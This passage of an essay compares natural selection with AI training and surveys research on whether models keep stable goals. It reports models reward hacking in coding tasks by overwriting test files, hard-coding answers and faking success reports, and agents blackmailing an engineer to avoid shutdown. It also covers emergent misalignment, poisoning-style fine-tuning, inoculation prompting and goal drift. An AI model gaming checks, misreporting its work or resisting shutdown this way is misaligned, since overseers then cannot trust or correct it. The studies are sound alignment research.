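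The writer Kaj Sotala replies that fitness was never a consistent target. Suppose half of the wing-colour genes in a moth population are the light variant, and each copy of the light variant leaves three copies in the next generation while each dark one leaves two. The new share of light variants is

$$p' = p\,\frac{w_{\text{light}}}{\bar w} = 0.5 \times \frac{3}{2.5} = 0.6,$$

where $w_{\text{light}}$ is the fitness of the light variant and $\bar w$ the average fitness. Fitness is a multiplier that measures how strongly selection favours light wings. If soot then blackens the trees, selection favours dark wings, and calling both changes "selection for fitness" hides the fact that the second undoes the first. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes a related point about motivation: as a population evolves, so do the conditions each individual faces, and the evolution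 of rewards therefore has no clear end point.

Sotala adds that people still want what selection favoured. Most want children, and in one 2022 survey only 22% neither had children nor wanted any. But people were also selected to want other things, and foragers limited family size by infanticide long before modern contraception. On this view, the human record is mildly reassuring. Humans were selected for a changing mixture of criteria, so an AI trained on one constant criterion should stick to it better than humans have stuck to reproduction.

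The point about infanticide is weak because pregnancy is dangerous and physically demanding, so contraception made a real difference. The target of selection was constant if we describe it as "more descendants", but not if we describe it as "light wings". Similarly, a Go program's best moves change with its opponents while its reward for winning stays the same. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggest that an inconsistent target can't be the whole explanation, since their fitness measure never changed and the best rewards still differed from it.

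Two other causes seem at least as important. Evidence about fitness arrives too late to learn from, and our ancestors met few situations in which wanting sex and caring for children led to different behaviour than trying to leave descendants would have. Sperm banks create such a situation, but they were absent from human evolution. Sotala is right, though, that human desires are not a random product of selection. Someone who knew which behaviours had helped our ancestors could have predicted most of those desires. It would have been harder to predict what people would do with them once they had contraception.

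### Why diverse tasks might produce a general goal

Reward plays a similar role in training to that of fitness in the moth equation. In one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, the change in the weights after an action is

$$\Delta w = \eta\, R\, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a \mid s),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step and $R$ is the reward that followed. The update makes the action $a$ more likely in situation $s$, in proportion to $R$. The reward is again only a multiplier, and nothing in the equation copies a description of it into the network. An action that the agent never tries can't be reinforced, however much it would have earned.

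An agent could still learn to pursue reward. Working out what will score well, and then doing it, can help in every task, while a habit of putting shoes on racks helps only in homes with racks.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues developed an argument of this kind in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They asked when training would produce a network that itself searches through possible actions and picks the one that best meets some objective. In their simple model, training has a total effort $P$ to spend. It spends $x$ on a general search procedure, which improves performance on every task by $f(x)$, and divides the rest among habits for $N$ separate tasks. The benefit per task is

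$$\frac{P - x}{N} + f(x).$$

If $f$ has diminishing returns, the best $x$ is where $f'(x) = 1/N$, so it makes sense to put more into search when there are more tasks. For example, if $P = 100$ and $f(x) = \sqrt{x}$, the best amount to put into search is 1 with two tasks, 25 with ten and all 100 with twenty.

The model explains why diverse tasks might favour search, but not what the network would search for. A proxy may be easier to represent or quicker to compute than the real criterion. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a child who stubs a toe. A child who cared only about genetic fitness would have to work out how the injury might affect their reproduction decades later, but one who dislikes pain can respond at once.

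They also distinguish two ways a network could come to pursue the training objective. Training could build the objective into the weights, which they call internalization, or the network could learn about the objective from its input and have the goal of pursuing whatever it has learned the objective to be. A robot of the first kind would want tidy rooms, while one of the second kind would look for signs of what the trainer will score that evening and aim for that. They expect the second route to be more likely when the input contains a lot of information about the objective, which agrees with the biological prediction about reliable cues.

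The second robot would act differently from home to home, but always in order to score well. Broad training could therefore produce a very stable goal that appears to change from one setting to another. That goal would also be the wrong one wherever scoring well differs from achieving the intended result. In CoinRun, running right always collected the coin during training, so the agent didn't need to track the coin itself. Coding tasks are different, because a model can often see or guess the tests that decide its reward.

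### Training on tasks that can be cheated

An experiment in July 2026 tested whether training on many such tasks would teach a general goal of this kind. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two language models with public weights, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a large and varied set of coding problems. Flaws in the problems let the models earn the reward without doing the work (reward hacking). Earlier experiments had mostly offered one to three tricks that always worked, but here many tricks depended on the details of the problem. Nobody told the models about the flaws.

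Both models learned to exploit them. They overwrote test files, looked up the expected answers and hard-coded them. GPT-OSS sometimes wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before doing so. In one set of tasks designed to resist simple tricks, it replaced the program that ran its commands with a dummy that always reported success.

The behaviour spread to tasks with a different structure. After training, both models tried to cheat more often, and succeeded more often, on several tests not used in training. In one, they played against a chess engine. Another gave them a chance to use more processors than the rules allowed, and a model found a different way to cheat, by doing long calculations before the timer started. Cheating also increased in the non-programming part of one test, so the models had learned more than a response to code.

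However, the models had not become determined reward-seekers. In a maze task, a model could have searched the computer's files, found the program that calculated its reward and seen how to exploit it. It usually didn't look, but the few times it did, it exploited the program. A number-guessing task gave a similar result. The models often tried the first trick they thought of and then stopped.

When a test had no clear or guessable reward, training changed almost nothing. Scores stayed near zero on six tests for behaviour such as sabotage and helping malicious users, except that Kimi sometimes failed the test of interfering with monitoring, both before and after training. In other experiments, training on reward hacking has led to much wider misbehaviour, known as emergent misalignment.

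Partway through training, the researchers also tried to provoke a wider effect by adding a prompt that said cheating was completely unacceptable. Cheating and reward dipped briefly and then recovered. The models' written reasoning never mentioned the prompt, and their scores on the misalignment tests still barely changed.

The researchers' best guess is that the models learned a variety of tricks and a slight drive to use them. The increase outside coding and the new tricks support the idea of a weak general goal of *apparent success*, meaning whatever makes the task look complete to the grader. So does the recovery from the prompt, since the models went back to what earned reward despite their instructions. Training had in effect supplied many distinguishing levels but rewarded the wrong goal on them, because passing the tests earned reward even when the problem remained unsolved.

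The near-zero results are evidence against a generally malicious character, but they provide little evidence about whether the models had learned to seek apparent success. An agent whose only goal is a high score should behave normally in those tests because it sees no score to earn. An agent that knows a few coding tricks but has no such goal should also behave normally.

The maze is better evidence against a strong goal, because there was a reward to find and the models seldom looked for it. But training had slightly penalized long answers, which may have discouraged the models from exploring. Nearly all the training tasks were about software, and Kimi was difficult to train. A longer or broader training run might have produced more consistent reward-seeking.

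A more decisive test would give the models tasks outside coding in which honest work scores badly, and tell them exactly how they will be scored so that they don't need to explore. If they pursued a high score over honest work, their behaviour in the maze was probably a failure to search. If they did the honest work, the toolkit would be the better explanation.

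## Do language models keep the same values from one context to another?

Unlike a simulated mouse in a maze, which has one goal that a programmer can write down, a language model has many tendencies that people call its values. These include honesty, concern for a user's safety and unwillingness to help with crimes. Researchers usually measure them by having another model judge how often the tested model's answers are dishonest or harmful. A model with stable values would behave much the same when the topic, format or assigned role changes.

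Developers first pretrain a language model to predict a huge collection of text, then post-train it on a smaller set of conversations and tasks to teach it how to behave. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples. Two of the earlier predictions apply to post-training and fine-tuning. A behaviour should become conditional if a reliable cue marks where training favours it, and general if training favours it whatever the cue.

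### Poison only in the fish

A model fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user may also start to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This is an example of emergent misalignment. One proposed remedy is to mix the bad training examples with many good ones. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether this removes the problem or only hides it.

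The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. Fish dishes made up 10, 20 or 30% of the recipes. They then asked each model eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, each in an ordinary and a sea-themed version.

The ordinary versions of the questions never produced a misaligned answer, whatever the share of poisoned recipes in the training data, but the sea-themed versions sometimes did. GPT-4o trained with 20% poisoned recipes gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. It did as well as before on a standard truthfulness test that didn't mention the sea. Neither sea-themed question asks for a recipe, so the model had learned something broader than giving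 poisoned fish recipes, but the misaligned answers appeared only in settings that resembled the bad examples.

A second experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. The researchers asked the original eight questions with and without a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. The prompt told the model to put its answer in a template that looked like Python code.

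| Model | Insecure code in training | Misaligned, no system prompt | Misaligned, code-like prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

These results look like a reaction norm, with the code-like prompt as the cue. The percentage of misaligned answers is $z = a + bC$, where $C$ is 1 when the prompt looks like code and 0 otherwise. For GPT-4o with a 20% share of insecure code, the intercept $a$ is below 0.4 and the slope $b$ is about 22. Dubiński and colleagues suggest a similar division of the effect of fine-tuning into an unconditional part and a conditional part. Mixing in good data removed most of the unconditional part but left much of the conditional part.

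The formula for the best slope, $b^* = BrV/(V+c)$, also helps explain why the share of bad data mattered so little. In the mixture, code always goes with insecure answers and chat with good ones, so the cue is perfectly reliable and $r = 1$. If responding to the cue carries no penalty ($c = 0$), the best slope is $B$ for any share between 0 and 100%. GPT-4o fits this well, since more than quadrupling the share of insecure code barely changed its behaviour under the code-like prompt, but GPT-4.1 fits less well.

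When all the training data is insecure code, the cue never varies, so $V = 0$ and training doesn't favour one slope over another. Misalignment then does appear in ordinary conversation. Dubiński and colleagues cite a rate of 20% for GPT-4o after training on insecure code alone, and 65% when the prompt resembles code. These figures come from earlier work and may not be strictly comparable with the table, but they suggest that a small amount of contrasting data can turn a general tendency into a mostly conditional one.

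Behaviour was less regular on individual questions than on average. On some questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then declined, and repeated training runs confirmed that this wasn't noise. The formula also covers only the situations that training rewards or penalizes. Neither dataset contained hostile answers to questions about boredom or money, so the model was extending what it had learned to situations that training hadn't directly covered.

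### Adding a cue on purpose

Some developers use conditional behaviour deliberately. In inoculation prompting, they take training examples that contain bad behaviour and add an instruction that makes the behaviour acceptable or expected. They leave the instruction out when people use the model. They hope the model will connect the bad behaviour with the instruction and behave normally without it. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used this method in training its Claude models.

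The researchers tested inoculation on a mixture of 3,000 harmless examples and 90 in which the assistant's answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography. All 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. Models trained on this mixture without inoculation gave their name as Hitler in 31% of tests that used the same format. The researchers then inoculated ten models by training them with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, the persona almost disappeared when the system prompt was left out, but restoring the prompt brought the persona back almost every time.

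Other prompts restored it too, including "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite. The cue was therefore less precise than its designers intended. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) found more generally that a prompt revives suppressed behaviour more strongly when it puts the model in an internal state closer to its state during training.

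The problem is smaller in some kinds of training. One experiment trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. Under the original inoculation prompt, the model then gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of the open questions when another model had written the training answers, but 11.6% when it had written them itself. Including written reasoning in the training examples also reduced the problem in another model. Anthropic's training has both features, so the risk there is probably lower than these experiments suggest, although none of them used reinforcement learning.

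Training on good data after the insecure code worked much better than mixing the two. When GPT-4o trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful chats, its rate of misaligned answers under the code-like prompt fell to 0.41%. Mixed training maintains the conditional behaviour because it keeps pairing code with insecure answers, while the later training on chats contains no such examples.

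### Cues that nobody meant to teach

The fish and the code templates were created for experiments, but ordinary post-training also contains cues. Developers assemble it from separate datasets, such as one for programming and one for refusing dangerous requests, and each has its own accidental style. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that models learn these accidental patterns along with the intended behaviour.

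When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the right answer was 5 + 8 = 13. It could do the sum, but something about the question triggered a habit of correcting the user. Claude Opus 4.5 treated a message from a parent who had accidentally locked a child in a room as an amusing riddle. GPT-5.1 responded to a list of everyday plans by writing a computer program, apparently because the list repeated the word "if".

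Murray and colleagues found such cases with an automated search that repeatedly combined features of prompts that had already caused failures. They then reworded the most successful prompts in 20 ways and sampled 100 responses to each. In most experiments, the models still failed tens of percent of the time, so the failures didn't depend on one exact wording. But the search selected for failures, so these rates don't show how often ordinary users encounter them.

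The companies behind these models don't publish their training data, so the researchers traced the causes of failures in Tülu 3, an open model whose training data is public. They could often explain a failure by a simple pattern in the data, such as a broad idea represented by only a narrow set of examples. Most of their cases concern when to write code, refuse or contradict the user, which are habits more than values. Sympathy for a frightened parent is closer to a value, but the model's response in that case also seems to have depended on a surface feature.

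### When good behaviour spreads too far

Values can also fail because they don't vary enough between contexts. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026), every training example was appropriate in its own context. For example, the researchers fine-tuned four small models to advise scientists to keep and share their research data. The models then gave similar advice about the personal data of people using a mobile app. The share of misaligned answers to such privacy questions rose from at most 2.4% before training to between 11.9% and 31.2% afterward.

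Farmers often select animals by sex for breeding, and models trained on questions about this similarly became more likely to endorse unequal treatment of men and women. The rate rose from at most 3.4% to between 29.2% and 51.1%. These models still looked almost normal on general tests of alignment.

The theory would predict this when training covers only one side of a distinction. Training a model on questions about research data and none about personal data does not teach it to treat the two differently. The underlying network also represented the two kinds of question similarly before fine-tuning. When Bakman and colleagues made the representations less similar during training, the problem shrank in most cases.

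They tried to repair the privacy failure by adding other data to the 1,000 training examples.

| Data added | Amount | Effect on privacy failures |
|---|---|---|
| General safety examples | Up to 4,000 | No reliable reduction |
| Good answers about personal data | 50 | Back to the rate before fine-tuning |

The 50 targeted examples made up less than 5% of the training data, while the 4,000 general ones made up 80%. This is strong evidence that the structure of variation matters more than its amount. Like the distinguishing levels in the mazes, the targeted examples showed the model where the behaviour it was learning would be wrong.

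An instruction to pay attention to context had mixed results and reduced privacy failures by at most 6 percentage points. Putting good examples about personal data in the prompt removed nearly all of these failures, but someone has to know which kind of question is affected in order to choose the examples.

The problem also arises with real data. Bakman and colleagues took Dolly, a popular public training set, and picked 391 examples in which the model has to choose among options. In one, it has to say which vehicles to avoid if you don't want to risk a flat tyre. After training on these examples, models became more likely to say which groups of job applicants an employer should avoid. Training on 391 random examples from the same set had a smaller effect.

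### From chat to tool use

Claude 4, a family of models that Anthropic released in 2025, showed a gap of this kind. Researchers put models from several companies in fictional scenarios where they worked as agents with tools such as email, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chat without tools.

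They considered whether some part of training had rewarded such behaviour, but this is unlikely because alignment improved during reinforcement learning. They think the model reverted to what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous machines. One result supports this. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the story had another name than when it was called Claude. Its good behaviour depended partly on its name, which had been present throughout its safety training.

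To reduce misaligned behaviour, Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples similar to the test scenarios, in which an assistant could have done something unethical but didn't. Misaligned behaviour on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

The researchers then improved the responses by telling the model to think carefully about honesty, rules and human oversight while it generated the examples. They removed these instructions before training. The assistant still did the right thing in each example, but explained its ethical reasons more often. Training on the best version of these examples reduced misaligned behaviour to about 3%, and training on a set almost three times as large reduced it to about 1%.

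A very different dataset of 3 million tokens (word fragments) did as well as the large set of near copies, which had about 85 million. In it, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and asked the AI for advice. The AI had no tools and nothing at stake. The researchers had Claude rewrite each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Without that step, the dataset had little effect.

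| Training scenarios | Weaker responses | Improved responses |
|---|---|---|
| Near copies of the tests, about 30 million tokens | 15% | 3% |
| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | 19% | 1% |

Better responses reduced misaligned behaviour by 12 to 18 percentage points (across the table's rows), while the kind of scenario made only a few points' difference (down its columns). The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since the researchers improved the two sets of responses in different ways. Even so, response quality explains most of the improvement, and the success of the advice data is weak evidence that diversity itself helps.

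Another experiment tested diversity more directly. The researchers started with simple chat tasks used for reinforcement learning. They added definitions of tools the model never needed and longer, more varied system prompts to some of the tasks, but left the users' requests unchanged. Including these tasks made the model improve faster on the three tests, by a small but significant amount. The theory predicts a gain because the added material breaks the link between good behaviour and plain chat. If refusing to do harm is right both with and without tools, the presence of tools is no longer a sign that different behaviour might be called for.

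The reasons may have mattered so much because an action alone fits many objectives. An assistant that doesn't blackmail anyone may object to blackmail, or may just have stayed on its assigned task. A written explanation rules out some of these alternatives, much as a distinguishing level does in a maze. This is an interpretation, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

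Training on near copies of a test can also make the test less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on such copies and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which never trained on near copies.

### Good behaviour that started in health

The advice dataset improved behaviour in a setting it didn't contain. In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this kind of transfer on a larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote conversations that called for one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and care about irreversible harm. The conversations covered 12 domains, including health, law and engineering, and many put the model under pressure or gave it conflicting aims. These conversations made up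 5% of one model's reinforcement learning, while a baseline model trained only on standard tasks with the same amount of computing power.

The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests, most of which other people had built for other purposes. The tests covered topics including deception, medical advice and cheating on code. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant. Here the valued behaviour stayed constant while topics and pressures varied, and the improvement was fairly general, as predicted.

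A control experiment used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead of the traits. It did not significantly improve results on any of ten representative tests, whereas rewarding the traits significantly improved results on seven. Varied conversations were therefore not enough to improve the results without a reward for the traits.

The researchers also trained a model to behave well using only health conversations for the special 5%. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests outside health, by an average of 11.3 points. One test used coding problems that the model could pass only by cheating, and its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

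This counts against the view that values need broad training to become general. It also seems to contradict the prediction about cues, because the topic of health perfectly identified the conversations in which these traits were rewarded, yet the model showed them on other topics too. GPT-4o, by contrast, had largely restricted its misbehaviour to the sea.

The difference may lie in the rest of the training data. In the recipe experiment, the safe dishes directly contradicted the poisoned ones, so the model had to tell them apart. In OpenAI's experiment, the other 95% of the data presumably did little to favour dishonesty or carelessness outside health. A cue that marks where a behaviour is rewarded may not make the behaviour conditional on that cue unless training also favours a different behaviour where the cue is absent. The formula behaves the same way, because $B$ measures how much the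 *best* trait changes with the environment. If honesty is best everywhere, or makes no difference outside health, nothing favours a steep slope.

This explanation remains untested. A direct test would train two models to be honest about health, reward only one of them for bluffing about, say, history, and then compare them. We also can't conclude that breadth is useless. The health-only model faced fewer tests than the model trained on all 12 domains, so their average gains aren't comparable, and both models had already learned from a vast range of text. Across OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of only about 0.11, so good behaviour isn't a single trait.

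### Harder to push towards harm

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested how far a prompt could change these values. They told each model to act as a careless medical adviser or as a careful one, and averaged its scores on five tests of health and mental health.

| Model | No added role | Careless adviser | Careful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.395 | 0.144 | 0.483 |
| Trained on beneficial traits | 0.455 | 0.336 | 0.548 |

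The careless role lowered the baseline's score by 0.251 and the trained model's by 0.119. The careful role raised both by about 0.09. In biological terms, training partly canalized the model against the careless role but left it plastic towards the careful one. This fits the training data, in which many conversations included pressure to behave badly and none rewarded giving in.

Part of the improvement could come from greater caution. The trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and its refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But in cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It may also have learned to recognize when it is being tested. On tests built from real users' conversations, which are harder to recognize, it did better on 14 of 16, but by a smaller average margin of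 3.6 points.

### Stories that did not reach the agent

Some attempts to teach general values have failed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports an experiment on midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. One model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose to behave well. A second was trained on the same number of documents about AI systems that chose to behave badly, and a third skipped midtraining. All three were then trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning.

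On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the models ranked in the expected order. In chat tests, the first two performed mostly alike, and both did at least as well as the third. When the models acted as agents, all three had about the same average, though some individual results favoured the model that had read about bad behaviour. OpenAI suggests that reading about failures may help a model learn what to avoid.

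This seems to conflict with Anthropic's results. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents, including discussions of Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI systems, and reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained two open models on documents explaining a set of principles, then on conversations that followed those principles. Misaligned behaviour in agent scenarios fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to these reductions.

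That last finding suggests a partial explanation. OpenAI left out safety training after training on the documents so that it could measure the documents' effect alone. Its models learned what an AI might do, but no later training rewarded them for doing it. The experiments also differed in their models, documents and tests, so the missing training may not be the whole reason. Still, OpenAI's result shows that training on material about good behaviour can change a model's answers to similar questions without changing what it does as an agent.

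A smaller experiment by Li and colleagues shows how documents can combine with later training. Two copies of a model were first given documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently. In one set, the reason was that the cheeses were affordable, and in the other, that they were American. Both copies were then trained on identical conversations expressing those preferences. The first came to favour affordable options in areas such as art and transport, and the second became more pro-American in its political opinions. The conversations fitted both values equally well, as running right fitted two goals in CoinRun, so the earlier documents determined which value each copy generalized.

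### Goals given in the prompt

Companies often give an agent its goal in the system prompt instead of training it in. Such a goal is meant to change with the prompt, so stability here means that the agent keeps following its instructions as other material accumulates in its context.

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no investment served both goals. Over 30 rounds of trading, the agent received news and emails with arguments for the other goal, but no order to switch. The researchers called any departure from the original goal "goal drift".

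All four models drifted when the prompt stated the goal plainly. When the goal was profit, their drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. A more emphatic prompt, which told the agent to ignore the other goal completely, greatly reduced drift. Drift was harder to prevent when the agent first had to pursue one goal temporarily and then return to its main one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed this almost perfectly even after more than 90,000 tokens, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds.

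The instructions might lose their influence simply because they are far back in the text. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a message of the same length that repeated one token, and drift was mostly much lower. In another version, they replaced the agent's earlier responses with random text, and drift increased with the number of these responses. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their past behaviour, but most of the relevant correlations weren't statistically significant. An agent that copied random text would also fail to trade at all, which counted as drift even though the agent wasn't pursuing another goal.

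Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. They scored drift from the agent's current investments:

$$\text{drift} = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{\text{money following the goal} - \text{money against it}}{\text{total money}}.$$

An agent with 70% of its money in line with its goal and 30% against it scores 0.3. Under pressure from emails and news, GPT-4o mini drifted again, but the scores of the seven newer models stayed close to 0 for all 30 rounds.

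The researchers then let GPT-4o mini run the fund until it had drifted, and had each newer model take over with the same instructions and that history in its context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted direct pressure, continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across versions of the trading test. A model that resists arguments for another goal may therefore still adopt that goal when its context shows an assistant already pursuing it.

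The agent has two cues to its objective here, the system prompt and the record of what it has apparently been doing. These usually agree, so the agent gets little practice in choosing between them during training. Similarly, the transformers trained on handwritten characters rarely had conflicts between the prompt and their weights during training. In ordinary text, what someone has done so far is a good guide to what they will do next, so a network trained to continue text might reasonably rely heavily on that record.

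A model's tendency to follow the system prompt over the user was only weakly linked to its resistance to drift. Qwen3-235B was among the better models at following the system prompt when a user directly contradicted it, yet it readily inherited drift. Menon and colleagues also changed the system prompt halfway through a run, so that the agent's own record conflicted with its new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasoned before acting usually switched to the new one.

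Some of what these studies count as drift may be poor execution. After one change of goal, several models identified the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell what they already held. GPT-5-mini drifted less when told explicitly in the prompt that the whole budget, including existing holdings, had to serve the goal.

Inherited drift was also weaker in a simulated emergency room, where most of the newer models recovered from the bad history. The system prompt told the agent to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths put pressure on it to treat the sickest first. An agent with a perfect score kept following its instructions while critically ill patients without insurance waited. A low drift score therefore shows that an agent's goal is stable, but the goal may not be a good one.

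## Does varied training make goals easier or harder to change later?

A model that keeps its goal through a long conversation may still lose it during further training. This matters most when the goal is wrong, as with the surface-clearing robot, because the model's makers then need to change it.

Biologists similarly ask whether past fluctuations in selection make a lineage change faster or more slowly when selection changes again. Good evidence supports both answers. A lineage that can respond to each change only through mutation may evolve to mutate back and forth more readily. When a lineage's members can instead sense the change, they can adjust without mutation, so their genes change less.

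### Goals that share their parts

Kashtan and Alon (2005), and the two of them with Noor (2007), evolved simulated logic circuits under goals that kept switching but shared sub-goals. A circuit's fitness was the proportion of possible inputs for which it gave the right output. Suppose the goal alternates between

$$(x \text{ XOR } y)\ \text{OR}\ (w \text{ XOR } z) \quad\text{and}\quad (x \text{ XOR } y)\ \text{AND}\ (w \text{ XOR } z),$$

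where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. These goals disagree on 8 of the 16 possible inputs, so a circuit that is perfect for one scores only 0.5 after a switch. If separate parts of the circuit compute the two XORs, a few mutations to the part that combines them can restore a perfect score. If the wiring is tangled, a change that helps one step of the calculation is likely to spoil another.

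Under such goals, the circuits evolved separate parts, or modules, and re-adapted within a few generations of each switch. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) call these modularly varying goals and say that they can also make evolution much faster than a constant goal does. A constant goal tends to produce compact, tangled circuits. In one example from *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity*, the evolved circuit had no modules and used 11 gates, the fewest that could do the job.

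Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, found that circuits that had evolved under modularly varying goals also adapted quickly to new goals that recombined the old sub-goals. By analogy, a tidying robot might have one part that works out who owns an object and another that works out where that person keeps things. A new household rule about storage would then require changing only the second part.

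Changing goals don't always produce modules. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, simulated gene networks that evolved under alternating targets did not become more modular, even when only half of the relevant genes affected the contest between host and parasite.

These circuits could not sense which goal applied. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* points out that a population under modularly varying goals has to change genetically after every switch.

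### Bacteria that evolved a mutational switch

In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) forced the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to make such changes for three years. Rainey's group had earlier evolved random switching in the same species. In still broth, some cells make cellulose and form a mat on the surface, which creates good conditions for cells that don't make cellulose. Those cells use up the oxygen, which favours mat-formers again.

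The researchers ran four groups of eight lineages and started each culture from a single colony of one type. If the other type didn't appear within a set time, six days in one direction and three in the other, they replaced the lineage with a copy of a surviving one. Lineages therefore competed over how reliably they could mutate to the required type.

One group died out. In two others, the winning lineages had lost a DNA-repair gene, which raised their mutation rate about 300-fold across the whole genome. Lineages in the last group evolved a more precise mechanism that relied on a gene that keeps cellulose production off, and in particular on a stretch of seven DNA letters near the start of that gene.

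Cells read genes three letters at a time. If a copying error duplicates the seven letters, the cell misreads everything after them, the gene stops working, and the cell makes cellulose. Losing the extra copy turns the gene back on. So does adding two more, because three extra copies contain 21 letters, a multiple of three. Repeats also make copying errors more likely. This kind of error was roughly 450 times as common as in the ancestor when the gene had one extra copy, and more than 10,000 times as common when it had five. After the switch evolved, the proportion of lineages that died at each transition fell from 26% to 10%.

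The gene had already accumulated 24 mutations. Each had produced the type of cell needed at the time, so no step required foresight. Some of them also made the gene more active, which happened to make copying errors more frequent.

The switch also evolved further when the researchers required faster changes. They started with 32 lineages that had one extra copy, kept the populations much smaller, and allowed only 24 hours for each transition. Every lineage that made the first transition by dropping the extra copy died at the next one. The lineages that lasted came from those that had gained copies instead. After ten transitions, the survivors had eight extra copies on average.

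Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their selection regime was contrived. Its most important feature was that it replaced lineages that failed to change. Ordinary training doesn't do this, because it adjusts a single network. A developer could add this kind of selection by training many networks, repeatedly changing their goals, and copying only those that retrained successfully.

### Returning to an old goal or learning a new one

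A lineage can return quickly to an old state without being good at reaching a new one. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2024) separated these abilities in Avida, a computer world where programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Programs run faster if they perform rewarded logical tasks. The researchers mostly used two environments, each penalizing tasks that the other rewarded, and the programs could not sense which one they were in.

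After about 30,000 generations, the researchers took the most common program from each population and made every version of it with one or two mutations, more than three million in all. They then counted the versions perfectly suited to the other environment.

| Environment during evolution | Median number of mutants suited to the other environment |
|---|---|
| Constant | 0 or 1 |
| Two environments, switching about every 300 generations | 4,556 |
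| Two environments, switching about every 30 generations | About 45,800 |
| Random set of rewarded tasks, redrawn about every 30 generations | 16 |

In the last two rows, the environment changed equally often. The random environment had 64 possible states and the recurring one had only two, but only the recurring one gave the programs many useful mutations. This again supports the claim that the structure of the variation matters more than its amount.

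However, when the researchers rewarded 127 tasks that none of the populations had met, the populations' histories made no detectable difference as long as they all had the same mutation rate. In a separate experiment, the mutation rate could also evolve. It stayed much higher when the environment switched every 30 generations than when it was constant. Descendants of the programs from the switching environment learned a median of 42 new tasks, compared with 30 for descendants of the original ancestor. When the researchers gave the evolved mutation rates to the other programs, they saw the same differences between environments.

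This suggests that alternating between two goals in training could make an agent quick to revert to either one without making it easier to correct in general. A robot trained alternately in homes and warehouses might revert to its warehouse behavior after a few updates, but learn a third job as slowly as any other robot.

### How flexible organisms shield their genes

The opposite prediction applies to organisms that can sense the change. In the earlier model, the trait is $z = a + bC$ and the best trait is $\theta = BE$. Suppose the cue is perfect, so $C = E$, and the intercept $a$ starts at 0. Selection then shifts the intercept in one generation by

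$$\Delta a = G\gamma(\theta - z) = G\gamma(B - b)E,$$

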